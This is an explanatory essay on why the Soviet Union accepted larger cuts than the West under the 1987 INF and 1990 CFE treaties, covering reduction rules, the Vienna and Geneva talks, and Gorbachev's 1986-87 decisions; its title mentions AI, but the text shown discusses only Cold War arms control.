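# Why the Soviet Union accepted larger cuts in the INF and CFE treaties, and when a leading AI power might do the same

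## What the two treaties cut, and what makes a reduction asymmetric

In December 1987 and November 1990, the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties that each obliged its side to destroy far more weapons than the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, with the United States, banned a class of land-based missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had 22 signatories, limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. Each treaty set the same rule for both sides, but the cuts were unequal because the Soviet side held more of the weapons covered.

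The two sides were military alliances. NATO, founded in 1949, joined the United States and Canada to most of western Europe and Turkey, and had 16 members by 1990. The Warsaw Pact, founded in 1955, joined the Soviet Union to the communist states of eastern Europe: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. East Germany merged into West Germany, and so into NATO, less than seven weeks before the CFE signing, which complicates the figures below. From the 1960s on, NATO's strategists believed that the Pact had so many more conventional weapons in central Europe that NATO would have to use nuclear weapons early to stop an attack. Falkenrath, in *CFE Treaty*, thinks this belief may have been exaggerated, but it gave the front-line states, especially West Germany, a strong interest in conventional arms control.

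### What each treaty covered

An arms control treaty of this period defined a class of weapon by features that outsiders could measure, such as range, weight or calibre. It then set a number, a deadline and a way to check compliance. Before 1987, the number normally capped future growth. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty* describes the treaty as the first to reduce nuclear arms instead of capping them. The treaty also brought in inspectors, whereas earlier treaties had relied mainly on spy satellites.

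The INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty text, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, separates intermediate-range missiles (above 1,000 km) from shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km), but it required both countries to eliminate both classes, along with their launchers and support equipment, within three years of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The difference in warheads was larger, at more than three to one, according to Clemens's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The ban did not cover missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, intercontinental missiles, or the British and French nuclear forces. Clemens adds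 that sceptics at the time objected that each side kept other missiles that could serve the same purpose and could reuse the warheads and guidance systems. The missile count therefore overstates how much striking power either country lost.

The CFE Treaty limited five classes of "treaty-limited equipment" but banned none outright. Article IV (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993) allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These limits applied only in the "area of application", the land from the Atlantic to the Urals, so equipment east of the Urals was not limited. The treaty did not limit the number of soldiers either. A state's "reduction liability" was the number of items it had to destroy or convert to reach its limit, and it had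 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do so.

Based on data exchanged in November 1990, the CFE treaty required the Warsaw Pact to cut 34,665 items and NATO 12,914, according to FAS's *Reduction Years*, a chapter on the treaty's implementation hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The NATO figure overstates what western armies gave up, since most of it was equipment that NATO had just inherited from East Germany. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum, printed with *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the chief American negotiator's farewell speech, excludes the East German weapons and puts NATO's cut at about 3,700 items, or 6 percent of its arsenal, against more than 30 percent for the Pact. The Pact's figure is also flawed, because Moscow had moved a great deal of equipment east of the Urals before the count.

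### Three ways to cut

Suppose one side, the larger party, holds 300 of some weapon and the other holds 200. Negotiators who want both sides to cut their holdings can choose among three rules.

| Rule | Larger party gives up | Smaller party gives up | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal cuts: each side destroys 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 and 100 |
| Equal percentage cuts: each side destroys half | 150 | 100 | 150 and 100 |
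| Equal ceiling: each side may keep 150 | 150 | 50 | 150 and 150 |

Cuts of equal size favour the larger party, even though they sound fair. If one party has 300 weapons and the other has 200, and each gives up 100, the larger party's lead stays at 100 but the ratio goes from 3:2 to 2:1. A second cut of 100 each would leave the larger party with 100 weapons and the smaller party with none.

An asymmetric reduction, in the plain sense of the term, is an agreed cut in which one side gives up more units than the other. Equal percentage cuts fit this definition when one party starts with more units, because that party gives up more. But they leave the ratio between the two sides unchanged, so the larger party keeps its lead.

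An equal ceiling eliminates the lead and leaves the two parties with the same number of weapons, so the cuts have to be asymmetric. If the ceiling is *c*, and *c* is no higher than 200, the larger party destroys 300 − *c* weapons and the smaller party destroys 200 − *c*. The difference is always 100, the size of the original lead, but the ratio between the cuts depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 200, the smaller party destroys nothing. With a ceiling of 150, the larger party destroys three weapons for every one that the smaller party destroys. With a ceiling of zero, the cuts are 300 and 200, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

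So a complete ban is the equal ceiling with the least lopsided ratio of cuts, although it requires the largest cuts from both sides. It is also an equal percentage cut, since each side gives up 100 percent.

The INF Treaty was a ban of this sort. The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Any common ceiling up to 846 missiles would have required the same 1,000 extra cuts from Moscow. If both sides had kept 500 missiles, the Soviet Union would have destroyed 1,346 and the United States 346, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1.

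The CFE ceilings, by contrast, were close to what NATO already had. Excluding the East German equipment, NATO was over the limit only in tanks and artillery, and the treaty would have let it add aircraft. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the Pact had to destroy more than nine items for each one NATO destroyed. So Falkenrath can describe the treaty as a system of equal ceilings and also write that in practice it forced steep reductions on the Soviet forces and hardly touched NATO's.

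A government's view of which rule is fair tends to depend on whether it has more or fewer weapons than the other side. Throughout the INF talks the United States, which had fewer of these missiles, insisted that any agreement give both sides equal limits and rights. Equal numbers can still leave one side stronger if its weapons are better. The Congressional Budget Office expected NATO's edge in quality to leave it ahead of the Pact once both alliances were down to the same CFE ceilings.

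### The larger party and the stronger party

The "larger party" is the state that has more of the weapon the treaty limits. A state can have more tanks than its rival and still be weaker in most other respects, as was roughly true of the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s.

The Soviet Union's lead in weapons was real. *The Soviet Economy Under a New Leader* (1986), a report to Congress by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, estimates what each country's armed forces acquired between 1974 and 1985. The Soviet Union acquired 27,000 tanks and the United States 8,400. For artillery the figures were 22,000 and 2,200. Of the nine kinds of hardware compared, the United States acquired more of only one, major surface warships, by 98 to 90. These figures cover worldwide purchases, so they don't show the balance in Europe. The Congressional Budget Office scored each side's weapons there by quality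 as well as number, and found that in 1988 the Pact's ground forces in central Europe still had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1. In the air the two alliances were close to level. The office warned that such scores are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the Pact's lead on the ground did not come only from having large numbers of old tanks.

The Soviet economy, however, was much smaller than the American one. The same 1986 report describes it as the world's second largest, with a "relatively backward technological base". GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 1990 that the CIA put it at about half the size of the American economy in 1989. NATO's declassified study *The Warsaw Pact* gives roughly the same proportion for 1980, and *Gorbachev's Economy*, a 1988 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, treats 55 percent as the maximum. The CIA's estimate is uncertain. MacEachin,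 a former head of Soviet analysis at the agency, acknowledges in his defence of its work, *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, that outside economists found flaws in its method, especially in the scale it used to compare the two economies. But even the highest of these estimates leaves a wide gap, and the comparison omits allies, which on the American side included West Germany, Britain, France and Italy.

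The Soviet Union was further behind in some technologies than in others. Each year the Pentagon compared the two countries in 20 basic technologies with military uses. The tally attached to the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) shows the United States ahead in 15 (including computers, microelectronics and radar), the Soviet Union ahead in two (conventional and nuclear warheads), and the countries level in three. A 1983 intelligence estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons generally about five years behind the West's, and as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing.

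Pentagon officials had budgets to defend, so they preferred to stress that the Soviet Union was closing the gap in weapons technology, as in the 1986 assessment quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'*. Yet two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon still rated the United States equal or superior in the quality of 25 out of 31 major weapon systems. The American lead was probably real, since the officials reporting it had the most reason to play up Soviet progress.

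The Soviet Union, which accepted the deeper cuts, was therefore the leader in tanks and intermediate-range missiles but not in the Cold War as a whole. Any lesson drawn from the two treaties has to distinguish between these two kinds of lead.

### Why Moscow agreed, and when

Three explanations are common. The first is economic strain. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, needed to hold down military spending to revive the economy, and MacEachin recounts that CIA analysts in 1987 and 1988 expected him to seek arms control agreements for this purpose. The second is a change of ideas. In their "new thinking", Gorbachev and his advisers held that security had to be mutual and could not be won by superior numbers. The third is military gain. In return for its own weapons, the Soviet Union got rid of weapons it feared, above all the American ballistic missiles in West Germany,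 whose warheads, according to Clemens, could reach the Kremlin's bomb shelters.

The dates in this list come mainly from NTI's page on the CFE Treaty, the State Department's history of the INF talks and Falkenrath.

- **1973:** NATO and Warsaw Pact states open talks in Vienna on reducing troops in central Europe. The talks never produce a treaty.
- **1977:** The Soviet Union begins to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that can reach all of western Europe.
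- **December 1979:** NATO decides to negotiate over the SS-20 and, if that fails, to station 572 American missiles in western Europe from 1983.
- **18 November 1981:** President Ronald Reagan proposes the "zero option", under which both sides would give up intermediate-range missiles altogether. Moscow refuses.
- **23 November 1983:** The Soviet delegation walks out of the missile talks as the first American missiles arrive.
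- **March 1985:** Gorbachev takes office. Talks resume, with missiles in Europe tied to strategic arms and missile defence.
- **October 1986:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik and agree on removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with 100 warheads left to each side elsewhere.
- **28 February 1987:** Moscow announces that it will sign a separate agreement on these missiles.
- **22 July 1987:** Gorbachev accepts the worldwide elimination of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles.
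- **8 December 1987:** Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty in Washington.
- **December 1988:** Gorbachev announces large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces at the United Nations.
- **9 March 1989:** The CFE negotiations begin in Vienna.
- **9 November 1989:** The Berlin Wall falls, in the same year as most of eastern Europe's communist governments.
- **3 October 1990:** Germany unites.
- **19 November 1990:** The 22 states sign the CFE Treaty in Paris.
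- **May 1991:** The United States and the Soviet Union destroy the last of their INF missiles.
- **14 June 1991:** Moscow pledges further cuts to settle a dispute over equipment that it had kept out of the CFE count.
- **December 1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves, eleven months before the CFE Treaty enters into force.

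## The earlier refusals, 1973-1983

Before Gorbachev, Soviet leaders twice turned down terms close to the ones Moscow later signed. At talks in Vienna that began in 1973, they refused to cut their troops in central Europe to the same level as NATO's. In Geneva, between 1981 and 1983, they refused to give up the SS-20 missile in return for the United States cancelling its planned missile deployment in Europe.

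### The Vienna troop talks

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks opened on 30 October 1973 among 12 NATO and seven Warsaw Pact states. They covered soldiers in the two German states, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both sides took part mainly for reasons other than a treaty. Brady (1981) writes in *Negotiating European Security* that Moscow joined in exchange for Western attendance at a separate conference it wanted on European security. The Nixon administration needed the talks as an argument against senators who were pressing to bring American troops home unilaterally. Because of that pressure, Moscow could hope to see some of those troops leave without making cuts in return.

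The West proposed an equal ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The West estimated in 1973 that the Pact had 925,000 in the area and NATO 777,000, so the Pact would have had to remove 225,000 and NATO 77,000. In the first phase, the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men with 1,700 tanks, and the United States would withdraw 29,000 men without their equipment. In December 1975 the West also offered to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 nuclear-capable aircraft and 36 Pershing launchers. Brady reports that some Western critics thought a common ceiling too generous to Moscow, because the Soviet Union could reinforce central Europe much faster than NATO could.

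The East proposed that each side cut about 17 percent. By Western estimates, that would have removed some 157,000 Pact soldiers and 132,000 NATO soldiers, leaving the Pact's lead unchanged at about 1.2 to 1. Moscow said the two sides were already equal, so the demand for larger Eastern cuts was a disguised attempt to gain an advantage. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, Soviet delegates objected even to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks.

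In June 1976 the East presented its own figure for its ground troops, 805,000, which was more than 150,000 below the Western estimate. Two years later it accepted the 700,000 ceiling, on condition that the West accept this figure. The condition removed most of what the concession would have cost, as Brady's numbers show:

| Whose count of Pact troops | Pact removes | NATO removes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
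| Western | more than 260,000 | 91,000 | about 2.9 to 1 |
| Eastern | 105,000 | 91,000 | about 1.2 to 1 |

By 1978 Moscow had accepted the principle of equal ceilings and was rejecting only the starting numbers that would have required it to make larger cuts than the West.

The two sides may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted only those doing jobs that normally belong to ground forces. Western negotiators asked for figures for each division to find out, and Eastern negotiators replied that this was a way to collect intelligence. But a good-faith difference over counting rules probably doesn't fully explain the dispute. Bluth, a professor at the University of Leeds who worked from newly opened archives, finds that the Eastern side was trying to preserve its military advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. This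 suggests that the East did not believe the two sides were level.

The worry about West Germany was real, and it made the Western offer less attractive than it looks from the totals. The West German army, the Bundeswehr, supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. Under a collective ceiling, it could have grown to replace American, British or Dutch soldiers who left. The East therefore demanded a separate ceiling for each country, and proportional cuts that would have taken about 45,000 men from the Bundeswehr. In July 1980 it softened this to a rule that no state could supply more than half of its alliance's total, which was similar to an idea the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had suggested the year before.

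Inspection was harder to settle. The West wanted observers, advance notice of troop movements and inspections on the ground. The East said that satellites were enough and that anything more was an excuse for spying. Hansard's *Vienna Conference (Disarmament)* records the British minister Douglas Hurd telling Parliament in June 1982 that, after 307 plenary meetings, the obstacles were still the lack of agreed data and effective verification.

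The talks became less ambitious over time. In December 1985 the West accepted the East's framework for a limited first phase, but in July 1986 Reagan complained that the Pact had not responded constructively, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986). By 1987 both sides conceded that they could manage only a first step involving fewer than 20,000 Soviet and American troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna*. The talks closed on 2 February 1989, according to NTI. Three days earlier the Pact had published new figures on its forces. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* called them "in the right ballpark".

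### NATO decides to deploy and negotiate

Because the SS-20 threatened western Europe but not the United States, Schmidt and others feared that an American president might not risk American cities to respond to an attack on Europe alone. In its "dual-track" decision of 12 December 1979, NATO offered talks and planned to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead, in five European countries.

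In *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a brief for the US Congress updated to January 1983, Sloan (1981) says that NATO wanted weapons in Europe that could strike Soviet territory, so that any European war would quickly involve the American strategic arsenal. He thinks it misleading to call the new missiles an answer to the SS-20. On this reasoning, NATO had a use for some of the missiles even if every SS-20 disappeared, and trading them all away didn't fully fit the purpose of deploying them.

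Moscow tried to prevent the deployment. In October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to limit the SS-20 if NATO put off its decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020) gives the proposed limit as 120 missiles. After NATO went ahead, the Soviet Union refused even preliminary talks unless the alliance reversed its decision. It dropped that condition in July 1980. By August 1981, NATO (1981) counted 252 SS-20 launchers in service with 756 warheads.

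### The zero option

Reagan's proposal of 18 November 1981 would have cancelled the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. Some of its sponsors expected Moscow to refuse. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger telling colleagues that October that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it and would lose face either way. Peter Swiers, a State Department official interviewed in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a set of diplomats' oral histories, recalled that the delegation's original instructions were to present the offer and go home if Moscow refused, and that someone then added a phrase telling it to listen to the Soviet reply. Moscow's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would have treated a more serious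 offer.

Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* puts the missiles Moscow would have had to give up in 1982 at 333 SS-20s and 280 older missiles. With three warheads on each SS-20 and one on each of the others, the total was 1,279 warheads, although Moscow already planned to retire the older missiles. In return, the United States would not have deployed 572 warheads that were not yet in Europe. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nitze on the day of the speech that there was "no possibility" of agreement. A retired American diplomat, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), compared the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds".

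Moscow officially objected that a balance already existed if one counted everything that could hit the Soviet Union from Europe, which meant American aircraft and British and French nuclear forces as well as the new missiles. It proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with the British and French forces counting against the Western total. Moscow had a point about geography. The SS-20 could not reach the United States, but the new American missiles could reach the Soviet Union, according to a Soviet-side argument recorded in a Wilson Center document. Sloan adds that Moscow also faced the nuclear forces of Britain, France and China, while Washington faced only those of the Soviet Union.

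Soviet officials objected most to the Pershing II, which they called a first-strike weapon because it could hit Soviet targets within minutes. According to Sloan, the missile as planned could not reach Moscow, but he thought a lighter payload could extend its range. Clemens, by contrast, later said that it threatened the Kremlin's shelters.

The details of the Soviet count were hard to defend. According to *The Euromissile Showdown*, one version included several hundred American fighter-bombers but left out 2,700 comparable Soviet planes. Moscow also kept claiming a balance even as it added more than 100 SS-20 launchers during the talks, according to *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988). The American arms control agency prepared this history for the Senate committee then considering the treaty. The agency had an interest in defending its own record, but its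 history gives the fullest account of what each side offered.

### The walk in the woods and the last offers

On 17 July 1982, during a walk in the hills near Geneva, Nitze went well beyond his instructions and showed his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, a 15-element outline. The United States would give up all 108 Pershing IIs, the missiles Moscow feared most, and deploy only some of its slower cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would sharply cut its SS-20s in Europe but keep some. Thomas Graham, a member of Nitze's delegation, told ADST that the two sides would have had equal numbers and that British and French missiles would not have counted.

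Both capitals rejected the formula. In Washington, Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to keep the Pershing II. Swiers gave a better reason for preferring zero. Inspectors could not reliably count mobile missiles, but under a complete ban a single sighting would prove a violation. General Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on strategic arms, says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused before Washington did. Moscow's motive is less certain. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* guessed that the Kremlin expected to do better by holding out for no American missiles, and the offers made before and after the walk fit this guess.

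| Date | Source of the proposal | Soviet missiles left | New American missiles left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | United States | None | None |
| From late 1981 | Soviet Union | Some, within a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft | None |
| July 1982 | Nitze and Kvitsinsky | A much smaller SS-20 force in Europe | Cruise missiles only |
| December 1982 | Soviet Union | About 162 SS-20s in Europe, to match British and French missiles | None |
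| March 1983 | United States | Equal warheads worldwide, at any level up to 572 | The same number |
| October 1983 | Soviet Union | About 140 SS-20s in Europe, and a freeze in Asia | None |
| 15 November 1983 | United States | 420 warheads worldwide | 420 warheads |

The Soviet Union offered to keep fewer SS-20s over time, but its offers still allowed no American missiles. An American assessment, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), had predicted this, judging that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether and had no interest in a smaller or later one.

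On 26 October 1983, Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s facing Europe from 243 to about 140 and hold those in Asia at 117, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. In November, Soviet ambassadors told west European governments that Nitze had suggested 120 SS-20s for Moscow and no deployment for NATO. The US government denied that he had, and Time traced the idea to Kvitsinsky. Time also implies that Kvitsinsky had been ready to give ground on the British and French forces. If so, Moscow could trade away its demand for compensation for those forces, but it would not accept any American missiles.

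Washington's final proposal was an equal worldwide limit of 420 warheads. Andropov had proposed to keep the same number in Europe, but a worldwide limit was much harsher. The Soviet Union had about 360 SS-20s with 1,080 warheads, so it would have had to cut 660, while the United States, with almost nothing in place, could have built up to 420. Moscow rejected the proposal.

The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershing II, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. By Staples's account, Moscow then moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, sent missile submarines closer to the American coast and, within a year, began more than ten new SS-20 bases.

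### What the American missiles changed

The United States had no missiles deployed to trade in 1981, but it did by 1987. This largely explains the first refusal, because Moscow had reason to think the missiles might never come. In 1982 Schmidt's government fell, more than 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn, and Congress withheld money to buy the Pershing II after failed tests. If Soviet leaders gave the deployment even odds, accepting zero would have meant scrapping 1,279 warheads to avoid an expected 286. Even a leader with a weak economy and no ideological objection to disarmament could have refused that trade.

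It explains the later acceptance of zero less well. By mid-1983 governments that backed the deployment had won elections in West Germany and Britain, but Moscow still would not accept a single American missile. After the missiles arrived, neither Andropov nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, accepted zero, which suggests that it mattered who was in charge. But the test was short, and only 118 of the planned 572 missiles were operational when the talks resumed in March 1985.

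Staples's overview attributes Moscow's eventual change of position mainly to American persistence and allied solidarity. The sequence of events is consistent with that, and Moscow might well have kept its SS-20s if NATO had backed down. But the Soviet leadership and economic position also changed between 1983 and 1987, so the dates alone do not show how much of the shift was due to NATO's missiles rather than to either of these.

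The Vienna talks partly test the explanations for both reversals. NATO had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in central Europe throughout, so it always had something to trade there, yet Moscow held out for 15 years before conceding on conventional arms at the end of 1988. A new Western bargaining chip therefore cannot be the common cause of both reversals. A change of outlook in Moscow or economic strain could be. A military explanation is also possible. Bluth finds that during the 1980s Soviet commanders came to believe that the conventional balance was shifting towards the West, which would have made the lead they had protected in Vienna worth less to them.

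## Giving up the SS-20 force, 1986-1987

Gorbachev took about 18 months to accept a ban on intermediate-range missiles. In January 1986 he offered to remove Soviet and American missiles of this class from Europe, as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons. He then dropped most of the offer's conditions.

| Date | Intermediate-range missiles Moscow would keep | What Moscow wanted in the same bargain |
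| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1986 | Those in Asia, for the time being | A timetable for abolishing all nuclear weapons, a ban on weapons in space, and a freeze on British, French and Chinese nuclear forces |
| October 1986 | 100 warheads in Asia | Deep cuts in long-range nuclear arms and limits on American missile defence |
| February 1987 | 100 warheads in Asia | Nothing on long-range arms or missile defence |
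| July 1987 | None | An end to shorter-range missiles as well, including West Germany's |

### A plan from the General Staff

The January plan came from the General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces. Savranskaya and Blanton trace it to the spring of 1985 in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of staff, told the diplomat Georgy Kornienko that a few officers were secretly drafting a programme to eliminate nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until Gorbachev seemed likely to accept it, after he had met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and found that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev approved the plan while on holiday in Crimea and took it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, in early January.

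In the first stage, lasting five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons (the long-range arms they aimed at each other's territory) and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and every nuclear power would give up its short-range battlefield weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also banned weapons in space and required strict observance of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

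None of these stages covered tanks or troops, where the Warsaw Pact had its lead, and this was much of their appeal to the General Staff. NATO expected to use nuclear weapons early if its armies were losing. Soviet war plans called for an advance of 150 km a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield the army would not manage even 50, and radiation would kill most of the soldiers. Nuclear weapons in Europe therefore cancelled much of the value of the Pact's larger forces, and abolishing them would restore it. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, later wrote that Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans happened to accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its conventional advantage. But Soviet planners had begun to doubt the size of that advantage once they counted NATO's aircraft, so the General Staff may have been less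 confident in it than Starodubov's account implies.

Akhromeyev probably did not expect the Americans to accept the proposal. According to Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, Andrei Grachev, the drafters put the chances close to zero and wanted a strong bargaining position and a propaganda success. Some of the American officials behind the zero option had thought the same way in 1981, yet both proposals led to the eventual ban.

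Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race no matter what, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Chernyaev later thought that the officers who wrote the plan had meant it mainly as propaganda. Grachev adds that Gorbachev was able to "trap" his commanders into supporting deep cuts by adopting a plan the military had written. These accounts rest heavily on diaries and memoirs. The General Staff's archives remain closed, so there is no good way to check what Akhromeyev believed at the time.

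Reagan was inclined to accept Gorbachev's plan, and wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." Many of his officials disagreed, as did nearly all the allies he consulted, though not the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Reagan's reply of 22 February 1986 took up only the intermediate-range missiles, the one part of the offer that the United States was willing to discuss on its own. Savranskaya and Blanton describe the INF Treaty as all that Moscow managed to salvage from the abolition plan.

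### Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev had planned what he offered there. A Hoover Press volume describes a Soviet paper called "Key Positions", which set out the Soviet position in advance and came with a draft Politburo resolution approving it.

At Reykjavik, Moscow dropped its claim to compensation for British and French missiles, although those forces were no smaller than before. The claim had been its main official argument against the zero option, and in December 1982 Moscow had valued the compensation at about 162 SS-20s. Three days after the summit, The Press' *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* (1986) reported that a Soviet envoy, Karpov, was about to discuss the change with British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher.

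The missiles in Asia took longer to settle. Gorbachev first proposed zero in Europe only. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan replied that he was disappointed, because Gorbachev had written to him that the two sides could find a formula for Asia. Reagan objected that the SS-20 was mobile and that the missiles in Asia worried America's allies there, according to an American record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* puts the number of SS-20s east of the Urals at 162, which could carry 486 warheads. The two leaders settled on 100 warheads there, enough for 33 missiles. The United States could also keep 100, but only on American territory.

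After the summit, Gorbachev said openly that he had proposed dropping all the interim options and going "back to the American proposal" for missiles in Europe (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Moscow had rejected that proposal outright in November 1981.

The summit still ended without a treaty, because Moscow would not sign an agreement on the missiles without a simultaneous one on strategic arms and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that Reagan had announced in 1983. Moscow wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories, and Reagan refused. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the Soviet defence ministry, which Akhromeyev represented at Reykjavik, had agreed to zero only as part of this package. For the ministry, giving up the SS-20s was one of the concessions it would make in return for limits on SDI.

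### Untying the package

In early February 1987 a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, visited Moscow. It included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. Akhromeyev told the group that the Soviet Union wanted to move forward, but only on the whole package. The visitors answered that the package made progress impossible. They also objected to abolishing nuclear weapons, and Kissinger cited Soviet superiority in conventional arms, the advantage that Starodubov says Akhromeyev had in mind.

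Alexander Yakovlev, a party secretary close to Gorbachev, analysed the visit in a memorandum dated 25 February. The National Security Archive (2019), which published a translation, calls it the most powerful single argument for "untying the package", meaning reaching a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe. The Archive finds it surprising that Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics and hardly at all from Soviet security or SDI. The right wing was strong in Reagan's administration, and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened the president. Yakovlev concluded that if Moscow wanted any agreement before Reagan left office in January 1989, it had to make a major new offer soon.

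Yakovlev also had a reason to act that week. The Soviet Union was due to resume nuclear testing on 26 February, which would damage Gorbachev's reputation in western Europe. A dramatic offer on missiles would limit the damage. Yakovlev implied that Moscow would have to make concessions, but that they need not affect Soviet security.

The Politburo met the next day. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister throughout the refusals of 1981 to 1983, proposed separating the missiles in Europe from the other issues. Gorbachev argued strongly for this as the only way to restart the stalled Geneva talks. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, repeated Yakovlev's point about the nuclear tests. According to the summary, all the Politburo members present spoke in favour, including Yegor Ligachev, the second most senior figure in the party,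 and the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, who later criticised the treaty.

The Archive's editors suspect that the leadership had made a preliminary decision in the Walnut Room before the session. If so, the agreement in the session is weak evidence of what each man thought. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the armed forces saw the decision as giving in to Reagan, but at first nobody wanted to oppose Gorbachev openly.

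Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that the entire Soviet leadership had come to see deploying medium-range missiles in Europe as a mistake. Sokolov's criticism of the treaty in later years does not contradict this, since he could have regretted the deployment and still wanted more in return for reversing it. The original decision may also have been easy to disown. Vitaly Kataev, an official in the party's defence industry department, told American interviewers that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had made it without expert advice, under pressure from the missile designers and factories.

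Gorbachev announced the change on television on 28 February. The same day the Soviet delegation in Geneva handed over a written proposal, which the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* reproduces in English. The Soviets proposed a separate treaty "without delay" on the Reykjavik terms. Both sides would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe within five years and could keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. Once the treaty was signed, Moscow would also withdraw the shorter-range missiles it had moved into East Germany and Czechoslovakia in response to NATO's deployment. The Soviets reminded the Americans that they had often promised an easy agreement if Moscow dropped the link, and challenged them to "prove it by deeds."

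Moscow separated only the missiles in Europe from the rest of the package. The text still tied strategic arms to an outcome that would keep weapons out of space. Gorbachev could no longer use the SS-20s as leverage against SDI, but he could still offer cuts in Soviet intercontinental missiles, which Washington also wanted. Savranskaya and Blanton think a treaty on strategic arms was his real priority. He hoped a quick agreement on the missiles in Europe would let him sign one while Reagan was still president, but the two countries did not sign the strategic arms treaty until July 1991, after Reagan had left office.

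NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, called the offer "a substantial step forward" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). On 3 March, Reagan welcomed it, credited the allies' firmness, and sent his negotiators a draft treaty to present the next day (Reagan Library, 1987). His statement also noted that he and Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva in 1985 to seek a separate agreement on these missiles. By his account, Moscow should not have insisted at Reykjavik on the link it had just dropped.

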